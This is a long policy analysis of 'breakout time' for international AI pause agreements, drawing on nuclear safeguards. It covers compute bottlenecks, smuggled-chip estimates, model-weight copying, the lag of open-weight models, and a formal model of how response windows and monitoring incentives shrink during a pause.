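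Outsiders would have trouble measuring this effect in time to use it. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could fit a pattern of one sudden jump followed by progress at the old rate. Anthropic's unreleased models made that pattern much less plausible. Even specialists had expected a smaller effect. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted that AI would speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times during the year. An inspector would need access to a company's most sensitive records to learn the current rate.

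AI also appears to be increasing output. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to OpenAI's Codex, a coding tool, merged very-high-effort code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from 2% a year earlier. But more code does not necessarily mean better models, especially if researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

### Whether compute is still the bottleneck

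Anthropic had a large supply of chips when its progress accelerated. A violator with a fixed supply might not be able to repeat that acceleration, since researchers need compute to test their ideas as well as to train the final model. On this view, adding automated researchers would mostly add to the experiments waiting for compute.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes in its model that only experiment compute drives algorithmic progress, so efficiency grows more slowly when compute does. The paper makes this assumption partly for simplicity and acknowledges that the model would fail if AI labour could speed up research without more compute.

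*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tries to estimate how easily research labour can replace compute. Its baseline model suggests that labour is a strong substitute, so a violator with capable AI could make up for a shortage of chips. An alternative model, which accounts for the growing size of experiments at the leading laboratories, suggests almost no substitution, in which case more labour would achieve little without more compute. The evidence for both results is thin, and the answer depends on whether useful discoveries require experiments near the size of the largest models.

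Some experience suggests that small experiments can mislead researchers about which methods will work at large scale. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Gundlach and colleagues point out the opposite risk, that researchers may discard a valuable method because its advantage doesn't show up in small tests. Both problems would be worse for a covert project that could not run large experiments.

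Compute may not be the only constraint. In a July 2026 report for Epoch AI, Phil Trammell argued that even millions of automated researchers might make only limited progress if they could not divide up their work and combine the results. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that a shortage of training data would slow AI's acceleration of its own development but not stop it.

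Some evidence from the laboratories suggests that AI progress does not depend entirely on growth in training compute. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Ho noted in February that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thought better data was probably the reason. But neither observation shows what would happen if a laboratory's total supply of compute stopped growing. Steady growth in compute could still be necessary for progress even if it does not explain why progress sped up.

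Ho leans towards thinking the bottlenecks are strong, but he gives about a 15% chance that fully automated research would raise efficiency by five orders of magnitude in a year. At that rate, the violator in the example would reach even 10^29 FLOP in about seven months.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* proposes randomised trials, which could help decide between the two views. In one such trial, a laboratory would give several research teams the same AI agents and equally skilled staff, but randomly assign them different amounts of compute for experiments. It would then test each team's best methods in both small and large training runs, with the sizes kept the same across teams.

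If teams with a tenth of the compute improved efficiency almost as quickly, AI labour can replace experiments, and limits on chips would do little to slow a violator's research. If their progress fell roughly in proportion to their compute, compute for experiments is a bottleneck, and a breakout estimate for a small project should use the top rows of the table. The final tests would show whether the improvements work only in large runs. Few organisations outside the leading laboratories have enough chips for such a trial, and the results would probably be the kind of information Anthropic removed from METR's report.

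## Records of chips and models: what can be counted and what can be copied

Limits on chips can slow a violator only if the other parties know how many chips it has. Before the 2025 strikes, inspectors had verified nearly all of Iran's 60% enriched uranium. Nobody has a comparable count of AI chips, because no government declares its chips to an international inspectorate. Researchers estimate the numbers from court papers, sales data and satellite photographs. An inventory for an AI agreement would also have to include trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy.

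### Counting smuggled chips

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought in chips with the computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s. That is about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. The estimate's 90% interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the top of that range smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI compute.

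Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways, first from chips diverted out of legitimate trade and then from sales to buyers in China. For the first estimate, its researchers added up the chips in indictments and news investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They subtracted some for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, they multiplied the likely number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each might handle, and got 700,000. They combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first.

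The two estimates agree fairly well, but neither is well supported. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in the allegations, most of which prosecutors had not yet proved in court. Scaling up from those allegations requires assuming what share of smuggling is detected. Epoch AI's central guess is about 25%, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and it gives both 60% and 80% as the top of its range. The grey-market estimate draws on earlier work by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. That work's interval for 2024 alone ran from 13,000 to 599,000 H100-equivalents. The newsletter ChinaTalk used the same work to produce its own total of 452,000, so its broad agreement with Epoch AI is only weak evidence that either total is right.

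Trade records offer a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, though these figures cover only one route.

The table shows how this uncertainty would affect a breakout estimate. It uses the previous section's illustrative endpoint of 10^28 FLOP and assumes that chips run at 40% of their rated speed and that one violator could gather all the smuggled chips into a single training run.

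| Smuggled H100-equivalents | Time if efficiency stays fixed | Time if efficiency triples yearly |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 33 months | 15 months |
| 660,000 | 15 months | 9 months |
| 1.6 million | 6 months | 5 months |

The assumption is extreme, since many separate buyers hold these chips. China could also declare the smuggled chips under a later agreement, even though smuggling them broke American export rules. The estimate is more useful for showing that outsiders without inspection access can count chips to within a factor of about five.

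### Locating the rest

Legally sold chips are easier to count because a few companies own most of them. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Inspectors with access to these five companies' records could therefore account for most of the total.

Locating the chips is harder. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that its database of AI data centres covered 46% of the world's deployed AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The share in large, visible sites could be higher, because the database consists mostly of American data centres and its coverage of other countries is still growing. When the database launched, the 13 large American sites in it held about 15% of the world total.

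Epoch AI's researchers look for cooling equipment, backup generators and electrical substations in satellite images, and they read building and air-quality permits. They estimate a site's power from the size and number of its cooling units, then infer how many chips that power could run. Where they had another figure for comparison, the cooling-based estimate was between 77% and 118% of it. But the method can fail badly with unfamiliar equipment. They once got an unrealistic 1.5 gigawatts for a single Microsoft building because they had mistaken one kind of cooling for another. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can house tens of thousands of chips. Researchers also often miss data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute.

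Even a well-documented site may have an unknown user, because cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs a proper count of China's compute and rules requiring sellers to identify their customers. It also expresses hope that officials already have a credible secret estimate.

Ordinary bookkeeping errors also matter at this scale. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records an April 2026 correction that removed about a million H100-equivalents, roughly 5% of the world total, because Epoch had counted some of Oracle's chips twice. The error was larger than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China.

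### Gaps in the nuclear accounts

Nuclear accounting starts with a state's report of its nuclear material, which inspectors check against the material itself and against records of what has entered and left each site. In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards in 190 states and could draw conclusions about 175 of them. The other 15 had an old version of an arrangement for states with very little nuclear material. According to the IAEA, that version suspends both the state's duty to submit an initial report and the inspectors' right to verify it.

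The accounts can also be incomplete from the start. The IAEA concluded that Iran had used undeclared material in an undeclared nuclear programme that ran until the early 2000s. The agency still cannot determine whether that material remains outside its safeguards.

Records of nuclear material become outdated when a state refuses access to inspectors. In July 2025 the IAEA reminded Iran that verification of its highly enriched uranium was overdue. Eleven months later the agency was "unable to discharge its safeguards responsibilities" in Iran, according to the Associated Press's *IAEA has been unable to inspect Iran's nuclear facilities hit in war* (2026). Reuters reported in November that Iran had not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025.

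Comparing chip estimates made without any inspections with Iran's accounts from before the bombing would be unfair. Chip records could probably be much better if owners had to declare their chips. In one case that Epoch AI describes, a Singaporean cloud company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. Nuclear inspectors look for this kind of discrepancy, and here a supplier found it by checking on a customer. The count does not show where the other 50,000 went, and Epoch AI's model allows that none of them reached China.

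The first declaration would be the hardest to check. Companies had sold some 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so inspectors would have to trace where years of past sales ended up, as nuclear inspectors are still trying to do with Iran's old uranium. New chips would be easier to track because few factories make them.

### Copies leave no gap in the accounts

Material accounting works for uranium because uranium does not multiply. If a plant received 100 kg and inspectors can find only 90 kg, the other 10 kg must be somewhere. Chips can be tracked the same way. But copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so a thief could take them without changing anything an inspector would count, though the owner might still notice the intrusion. Inspectors also couldn't work out the total number of copies from the number the developer made, because every copy can be copied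 again.

Copying a model also takes far less computation than training it. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train. A hundred H100s would need more than four and a half years to do that training, but anyone can now download the model.

Keeping the weights secret only partly protects a model's abilities. If a company sells access to a model, a competitor can train another model on its answers, a method called distillation. The competitor still needs chips, and the new model may have only some of the original's abilities.

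Research ideas spread even more easily. Google researchers published the Transformer design in 2017, and every developer could then benefit from its greater efficiency. Staff who change employers also take their knowledge of unpublished methods with them.

Nuclear knowledge spreads too, and Iran had access to a bomb design from the black market. But a state that obtains a design still needs months to enrich uranium, whereas a better training method reduces the computing that a violator has left to do.

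### How far open-weight models trail

The delay between the best closed models and the best downloadable ones gives some idea of how fast capabilities spread. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts each major open-weight model's lag from the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as well on a general index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, only because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

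Other general measures give longer lags. *Open-weight models* reports that the average lag on Epoch AI's own index has been four months since January 2026, up from about three in October 2025. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers may have trained on some of the public questions, so the private tests are probably the better guide.

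Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates that the best open-weight model at that time was six to seven months behind the frontier in cybersecurity. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the previous version, GLM-5.2, on 70 short hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on the short tasks and just under seven on the simulated attacks. AISI had earlier found a lag of six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025.

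It isn't clear whether hacking ability spreads more slowly than general ability. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, to be similar overall to a closed model from December 2025 and similar in cybersecurity to one from February 2026. GLM-5.2 was therefore six months behind in general ability but only four months behind in hacking.

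Estimates of how far open-weight models lag behind the leading models range from two to ten months, depending on the model and the test. All come from a period of open competition, when the developers of open-weight models could train on large clusters and study the leaders' products. If the leading laboratories stopped at an agreed level, the others could probably reach it within a year unless the agreement also stopped them. Negotiators would be wise to assume that a violator would start from the permitted level, even if its own models are well below it today.

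### When the starting point jumps

Analysts could revise Iran's breakout time as its stock of enriched uranium grew by a few kilograms at a time. An AI violator's starting point can improve in a single day, when someone publishes a stronger model or a thief copies one. The next table compares two ways for a covert project to get a model at least as good as Kimi K2.5: repeating the whole training run, or downloading the model and training it further with 10^23 FLOP, the most that MIRI's draft treaty would allow for an existing model. Both estimates assume that the chips run at 40% of their rated speed and that efficiency stays fixed.

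| Hidden H100s | Training from the beginning | Downloading and adding 10^23 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 29 years | 6 months |
| 100 | 4.6 years | 29 days |
| 1,000 | 5.6 months | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 17 days | 7 hours |

Published models save the smallest projects the most time. MIRI's draft would leave small groups of chips unmonitored, which looks safe if every project has to train its own model but less safe if a project can start with a good one. How much less safe depends on whether 10^23 FLOP of further training could make a permitted model dangerous, which nobody knows. Such small groups of chips might also lack the memory to train a model as large as Kimi K2.5.

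When a state makes a bomb, its rivals may want one too, but each has to enrich its own uranium. If a violator trained a dangerous AI model and then published it or had it stolen, the breakout time would fall to zero for everyone else with enough chips to run it. The response would therefore have to come before the weights spread, which could be well before anyone used the model to do harm.

Capabilities can spread quickly even when a developer guards its weights. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that five months later anyone could download a model with strong abilities of the same kind. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, but Barry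 also ranks GLM-5.3 as the strongest open-weight model in cybersecurity. Anthropic's restrictions did give defenders some time, which they used to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software.

Once a model's weights are published, the release cannot be reversed. AISI points out that users can then remove the safeguards, pass copies on and run them on unmonitored private systems. The JCPOA's negotiators could reverse years of enrichment, and add months to the breakout time, by having Iran ship most of its low-enriched uranium abroad, but negotiators of an AI agreement cannot recall published models. They can ban new releases, but every breakout estimate has to start from the capability of the best model already available to download, which can only rise.

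### What a violator cannot copy

A copied model does nothing until someone runs it on chips. How much the need for chips limits a violator depends on the danger. A few chips may be enough for hacking. AISI's simulated attacks cost about $46 per attempt with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, and Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that had been published but not yet distributed into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Open-weight models also become easier to run over time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the best AI from a year or less before.

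A project that wanted to automate AI research with the equivalent of thousands of researchers would need a large data centre, because research agents take so much computing power to run, even if it had obtained the weights cheaply.

Copying also gives a violator only the capabilities of the best model it can obtain. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 on Raschka's index when the leading closed model scored 368. If the dangerous level is above every existing model, the violator still has to train a more capable one, which requires chips. The chip inventory therefore remains useful against large covert projects, provided the estimate starts from the best model the violator can obtain.

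Laboratories can keep a model's weights closed, at least for a time. AISI has tracked models' hacking ability since 2023, and the most capable models in its tests have always been closed. An agreement could require laboratories to guard their strongest models more heavily or to delete them. Inspectors could watch a laboratory erase its known copies, but they would have trouble proving that no others existed.

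Deleting a model would also lengthen breakout time less than removing uranium does, because the developer could probably rebuild the model with less compute than it first took. Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4, a closed model released six months earlier, have nearly the same score on Epoch AI's index, but Epoch estimates that Grok 4 took about 86 times as much compute to train. The Grok 4 figure is speculative and a single pair of models can mislead, but even a much smaller reduction in compute would take months off the time needed to replace a deleted model.

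## A formal model of how response time shrinks during an AI pause

A violator that has obtained a rival's best model still needs chips to improve on it. Many proposals for a pause would let data centres keep expanding to serve customers, so every party's supply of chips would grow even if nobody cheated. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan works out how this growth affects the time rivals have to respond. In the main example, a leading country and a follower stop improving their AI for 36 months but continue their safety research.

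### How the two countries advance

Gan assumes that each country's compute, K, grows exponentially, with time t in months:

K(t) = K₀ e^(gt)

The growth rate g makes compute double every six months, or quadruple every year. Capability, F, is an index. It stands at 0 when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and at 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader's capability grows at this rate:

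dF/dt = φ(F) × (xK)^ε

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research, and φ(F) is the productivity of that research, which rises tenfold as F goes from 0 to 1 because better models help more with the work. The exponent ε is one half, so a country needs four times the research compute to double its pace. Starting from F = 0, a leader that spends half its compute on research reaches 0.5 after about 15 months and 1 after 18.

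The follower's capability, F_B, grows in two ways:

dF_B/dt = a e^(γt) φ(F_B)/φ(0) + δ(F − F_B)

The first term is the follower's own research. It starts at a base speed a and grows with research capacity, which doubles every year (γ is half of g because of the exponent). The second term is diffusion, what the follower learns from the leader's work. It closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month (10.6% in the main example) and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

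Diffusion is fast while the gap is wide and slows as the gap narrows, because less remains to copy. Diffusion alone could never close the gap completely, so the follower has to close the rest through its own research.

### Four measures of a lead

The model uses four quantities that are easy to confuse.

| Quantity | Meaning | Value when the pause begins |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gap | F − F_B | 0.058 on the index |
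| Calendar lag | time since the leader was at the follower's present level | 6 months |
| Catch-up time | time the follower would need to reach a leader that had halted | 12 months |
| Response window | catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its programme | 12 months, if it can restart at once |

Catch-up time is longer than the lag because diffusion fades. If the follower's own research ran at a constant speed a, the catch-up time from a gap G would be:

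T = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG / a

The variable u is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader halts. If u is 3.9, the follower takes twice as long as the lag to catch up.

The lag and catch-up time come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. It puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months and estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted, since much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Gan works backwards from these judgements to calculate that diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress. Nobody has measured that share, and small changes in the lag change the calculated figure a lot. With a 12-month catch-up time, the constant-speed formula gives 94% for a four-month lag and 58% for an eight-month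 one.

### Losing time while both sides comply

During the pause, both capability levels stay fixed, so the gap between them does not change, but compute keeps doubling. After two years, each country has 16 times as much compute and four times the research capacity, so a secret programme launched then would close the gap in less than half the time it would have taken at the start of the pause.

| Month of the pause | Catch-up time after a secret start |
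|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months |
| 6 | 10.25 |
| 12 | 8.61 |
| 18 | 7.10 |
| 24 | 5.74 |

The leader keeps its lead only if it can detect the violation and restart within the catch-up time. Nuclear breakout time was useful because it allowed the same kind of comparison, but in an AI pause the catch-up time shrinks every month. If negotiators fixed a detection standard at the start, it would soon be too loose. If the follower cheated in month 12 and inspectors found out ten months later, they would have met a one-year standard, but the follower would have overtaken the leader more than a month before they found out. Iran's one-year breakout time, by contrast, would have held under full compliance until the JCPOA's limits began to expire.

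Gan's model also doesn't need an AI equivalent of the significant quantity. A breakout ends when the follower passes the leader's frozen capability, so negotiators don't have to agree on what level of AI is dangerous. They do have to accept that being overtaken is what they should fear, which is a large assumption.

### Why either side would keep to the pause

Enough time to respond doesn't guarantee that a country will comply or pay for the inspections. Gan examines this by giving each government four possible outcomes, valued in arbitrary units.

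| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both keep the pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

The values combine survival, control over the future and the cost of development. Survival is worth 1. Full control is worth 4, and the countries split it evenly unless one breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. The development cost is 0.8 for racing and 0.2 for pausing. Keeping the pause is therefore worth 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2, or 2.5, to each country.

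Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing whatever its rival does, and both end up with 1.0 when they could have had 2.5. Monitoring changes this because a cheat might be caught. Suppose inspections of a cheating country produce an average of m findings a month. The chance that they find nothing during a response window of w months is e^(−mw). If they catch the cheating in time, the rival restarts and both countries race. The threat to restart is believable because racing is worth 1.0 to the rival, while waiting is worth 0.6.

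Cheating does not pay if its expected value is no higher than that of compliance:

3.2 × e^(−mw) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5

This requires the chance of escape to be 68% or less, so m must be at least 0.383 / w. A shorter window therefore requires more intensive monitoring.

The second condition concerns consent. Each country pays 27m for the monitoring, and cooperation is worth 1.5 more to it than a race. Neither will pay more than it gains, so m can be at most 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if:

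w ≥ 0.383 / 0.0556 ≈ 6.89 months

The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.89 months at month 18.9 of the pause. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but the burden of monitoring would exceed the agreement's value to each country. By month 24, the value of cooperation minus the burden of monitoring is 0.7, which is less than the value of an open race.

If monitoring cost half as much, the countries would need a window of only 3.45 months, and the agreement could hold until month 31.8. By then, less time would remain in the scheduled pause than a violator would need to catch up, so the leader would restart before a violator could pass it. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would need 13.8 months, which is more than they have even on the first day, so the agreement could never begin.

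The countries could also commit to equal amounts of safety research and verify compliance. In Gan's simulations, this cuts the risk of catastrophe over a 36-month pause from 2.3% to 1.6%. Applying the same proportional cut to the game's 10% risk lowers it to 6.8%, which makes cheating less tempting and monitoring more worthwhile. The necessary window falls to 5.44 months, and the agreement can hold until month 25.5.

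Deterrence of this kind offers much less protection than the nuclear rule, which requires inspectors to find a violation in time. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time. On the first day of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed for deterrence would take an average of 31 months to expose a cheat, although the window is only 12 months. Cutting the chance of success to 10% would require six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, against a gain of 1.5. A government that regarded a single successful breakout as a disaster would probably want that protection, but on these numbers a voluntary agreement could not provide it.

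### Rivals of similar strength

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but six months behind, needs only 4.4 months to catch up. Deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. The agreement could not start at the original monitoring cost, but it could at half that cost.

How the follower has kept pace so far also matters. A follower that has relied on copying slows down as it approaches a halted leader, while one that has relied on its own research speeds up as its compute grows. When Gan keeps the six-month lag but reduces diffusion's share of the follower's progress from 81% to 41%, the initial catch-up time drops from 12 months to 7.6, and the last month at which the agreement can hold moves from 18.9 to 2.5. A follower that copied nothing would catch up in six months, too soon for any agreement. Negotiators for the United States and China would therefore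 need to know both the lag and how much of China's progress depends on American work.

Countries with equal capability have no catch-up time at all, since whichever cheats is ahead at once. Gan asks instead how large a lead would be decisive. If it takes as much progress as an unrestricted programme makes in its first Δ months, the response window at month d of the pause is:

w(d) = (1/γ) ln[1 + (e^(γΔ) − 1) e^(−γd)]

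If Δ is 12 months, the window is 12 months at the start, 7.0 after one year and 3.9 after two, and the agreement can hold until month 12.4. If a six-month lead is decisive, the agreement cannot begin. If a country has to go all the way from 0 to 1 to win, the agreement can hold until month 22.8.

### How much the dates depend on assumptions

The fall in catch-up time is the firmest result, because Gan proves that it follows whenever research capacity keeps growing while both capability levels stand still. The dates are much less certain. The AI Futures Project offered its 18-month takeoff and risk figures only "for the sake of example", and Gan acknowledges that the values placed on survival and control are not based on evidence. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results.

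| Change to the main example | Last month at which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Getting from 0 to 1 takes 36 months | 19.1 |
| The leader's window also shrinks as compute grows | 12.4 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race | 10.8 |

The third row covers cheating by the leader. Gan calculates the follower's window from the equations but assumes the follower would have 12 months to respond to a breakout by the leader. That is generous, since the leader's secret programme would also benefit from growing compute. The earlier date applies if 12 months of full-speed progress would give the leader a decisive advantage.

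The leader can be overtaken during the pause and still finish first. Suppose the follower cheats from the first day and the leader does nothing for all 36 months. The follower passes the leader's frozen level, but the leader then restarts with three years of accumulated compute and still reaches 1 first, at month 39.6. At the same level and date, the follower's research runs at only 13% of the leader's pace. If the danger lies in who finishes first, this follower's breakout would not be decisive. The clock therefore matters here only if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it for an attack.

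The game also assumes lower risks than the takeoff model it builds on, in which a race between the two countries has an 80% chance of causing catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to restart is not credible and monitoring deters nobody. Six months of safety research lower the risk of a race enough to make the threat credible, and the agreement can then hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If Gan instead lowers the risk of a full-speed takeoff from 75% to 25%, the agreement lasts only until month 0.1, because cooperation is then worth too little.

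The model omits the security risk of monitoring. Gan cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to verify it can endanger a country's security. The figure of 27m covers only the resources that inspections use. With the example's other values unchanged, an agreement cannot start if that figure exceeds 47m, so adding a security risk equivalent to three-quarters of those resources would be enough to prevent one. The model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. However, it treats the agreement as a game played once, and governments that expected to renew it repeatedly might cooperate more readily.

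Compute has lately grown more slowly than the model assumes. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, and in November 2026 its *Data Insights* put annual growth in compute capacity at 2.6-fold. In the model, compute has grown about ninefold by month 18.9 of the pause. At the measured rates, that growth would take 24 to 27 months, which roughly indicates how much later the date would fall. The date could move much further in the AI 2040 scenario, whose five-year pause Gan wants to test. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* quotes the scenario's compute growth for 2034 to 2040 as 0.1 to 0.3 orders of magnitude a year, so a ninefold increase would take about 3 to 9.5 years.

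Compute might also speed up research more than the model assumes. With an exponent of one half, ten times the compute makes research 3.2 times as fast. Forethought cites an estimate of about five times as fast for a takeoff driven by better software. If that estimate is right, the same growth in chips would shrink the response window faster.

### Would capping chip production stop the clock?

In Gan's equations, a cap on compute would stop the follower's catch-up time from shrinking as the pause goes on. If factories could replace worn-out chips but add no more, a secret programme launched in the third year would have no more compute than one launched on the first day. With the other values unchanged, a freeze at the start would hold the catch-up time at about 15 months, longer than 12 because the violator's compute would no longer grow during the catch-up. A freeze after one year of growth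 would hold it at about 10 months, so delay in agreeing a cap would permanently shorten the catch-up time.

MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, would let its governing council limit yearly chip production, allowing replacement and modest expansion, so that no country could build up capacity for a rapid breakout. It treats chipmaking equipment as a greater danger than chips, which last only a few years, because a country could join, build up its own chip industry and then withdraw. Members could therefore expect approval to buy chips from one another, but the whole council would have to agree to any transfer of manufacturing equipment.

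Governments could probably enforce a cap on new production. *How to Catch a GPU* considers even a complete halt feasible because the supply chain is so concentrated. Under a halt, research capacity would shrink as old chips failed, and catch-up time would lengthen. MIRI's drafters decided against shutting down production or destroying existing chips. They think inspectors can track chips and check their use, and they doubt that a longer breakout time is clearly worth the loss.

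Better algorithms could make the response time start shrinking again. Gan assumes that complying countries stop capability research, so a violator has no new methods to exploit. If algorithmic efficiency kept rising at close to recent rates, a cap on chips would achieve little. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts research into training methods and chip design. Forethought points out that if companies may publish new methods that the agreement forbids them to use, a violator could adopt several years' worth of them at once.

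Forethought nevertheless leans towards limiting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. Governments could add data centres later, but they would be very reluctant to destroy compute they had already allowed to grow. The AI Futures Project has a related worry, that compute left idle under an international agreement could make progress extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. But Forethought also thinks extra compute is probably a safer way to improve AI than new software, because developers can use it to run large models whose reasoning people can read. Software is also more likely to leak to covert projects.

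The commercial cost of a cap would also reduce the gain from cooperation, and with it the amount countries would pay for monitoring. With Gan's values and a steady 12-month window, countries would be unwilling to pay for enough monitoring to deter cheating if the cap reduced the value of cooperation by more than about 0.24 for each country, roughly a sixth of the gain.

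## Scenario estimates and treaty proposals that use AI breakout time

People who keep the idea of breakout time for AI have changed what they use it for. One proposal adds a large safety margin to the estimate. Another treats it as the deadline for an agreement to achieve its purpose. MIRI's draft treaty accepts that breakout time may be short and relies more on inspections, bans on research and the threat of force.

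### A ceiling set by time

*AI Breakout Time*, the essay modelled on the JCPOA, appeared on the forum LessWrong in September 2026. It argues against freezing AI just below the dangerous level. A model 80% of the way there may be harmless in itself, but it also speeds up research, so a violator could cover the last fifth of the distance faster than the fifth before it. The essay therefore proposes choosing the breakout time first, at least two to three years, and then finding a permitted level that far from danger. It defines danger as AI that can improve itself without human help, or that can help someone carry out a biological attack.

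According to the essay, the estimate will probably be wrong. The goal is to be confident that the true figure is at least a year, a threshold the essay describes as arbitrary but long enough for slow institutions to react. It argues that aiming for three years and getting one is better than aiming for one and getting four months.

A threefold margin covers some errors better than others. In the earlier example, a violator with 100,000 H100s needs 10^28 FLOP. If efficiency triples every year, the breakout time is 2.1 years, and the margin covers a true time as short as 0.7 years. If efficiency grew fiftyfold a year, the breakout time would be 0.9 years, still within the margin. But if the dangerous model needed only 10^27 FLOP, the violator would finish in 0.6 years. A tenfold error in the compute needed therefore exceeds the margin, and the compute limits in existing proposals differ by a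 factor of a thousand.

The target of two to three years is also hard to reach from where AI is now. The essay predicts fully self-improving AI within one to two years at current rates, so freezing today's best models would not leave enough time. It tentatively suggests destroying the weights of at least GPT-6, Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1. Rivals would lose ground too, because many of them train their models on the leaders' outputs.

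Deleting models cannot set anyone back further than the best model already available to download. The essay estimates that open-weight models are six to eight months behind closed ones. Adding that lag to its forecast gives 18 to 32 months from the best downloadable model to self-improving AI. With the three-month lag that Raschka measured in December, the range is 15 to 27 months. These figures assume that a violator moves at the pace of the leading laboratories, and one with fewer chips would take longer. Limits on chips would then have to provide most of the margin.

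### Lowering the ceiling after a leak

The essay proposes letting the authority in charge of a pause lower the ceiling when circumstances change. In its example, the agreement permits Model 8, which is 20% more powerful than Model 7, and the best open-weight model is only as good as Model 5. Someone then leaks a method that raises efficiency by 20%. The authority responds by ordering Model 8 destroyed and making Model 7 the new ceiling.

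This works only while the ceiling is above the best public model. If each step down offsets a 20% efficiency gain, the authority can go down three steps, from Model 8 to Model 5, and offset a total gain of about 73%. Efficiency would grow that much in six months at the recent threefold yearly rate, or in nearly six years if the agreement held leaks to 10% a year. The essay calls this a toy example because capability and efficiency aren't the same thing, but there is a limit to how far the ceiling can fall whatever the numbers are.

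Once somebody publishes a model above the ceiling, lowering the ceiling does nothing about that model. The essay proposes cutting the amount of compute anyone may hold, so that a violator starting from the better model makes slower progress. An authority could repeat the cuts, but they would restrict every lawful user of AI, while the person who published the model might lose nothing.

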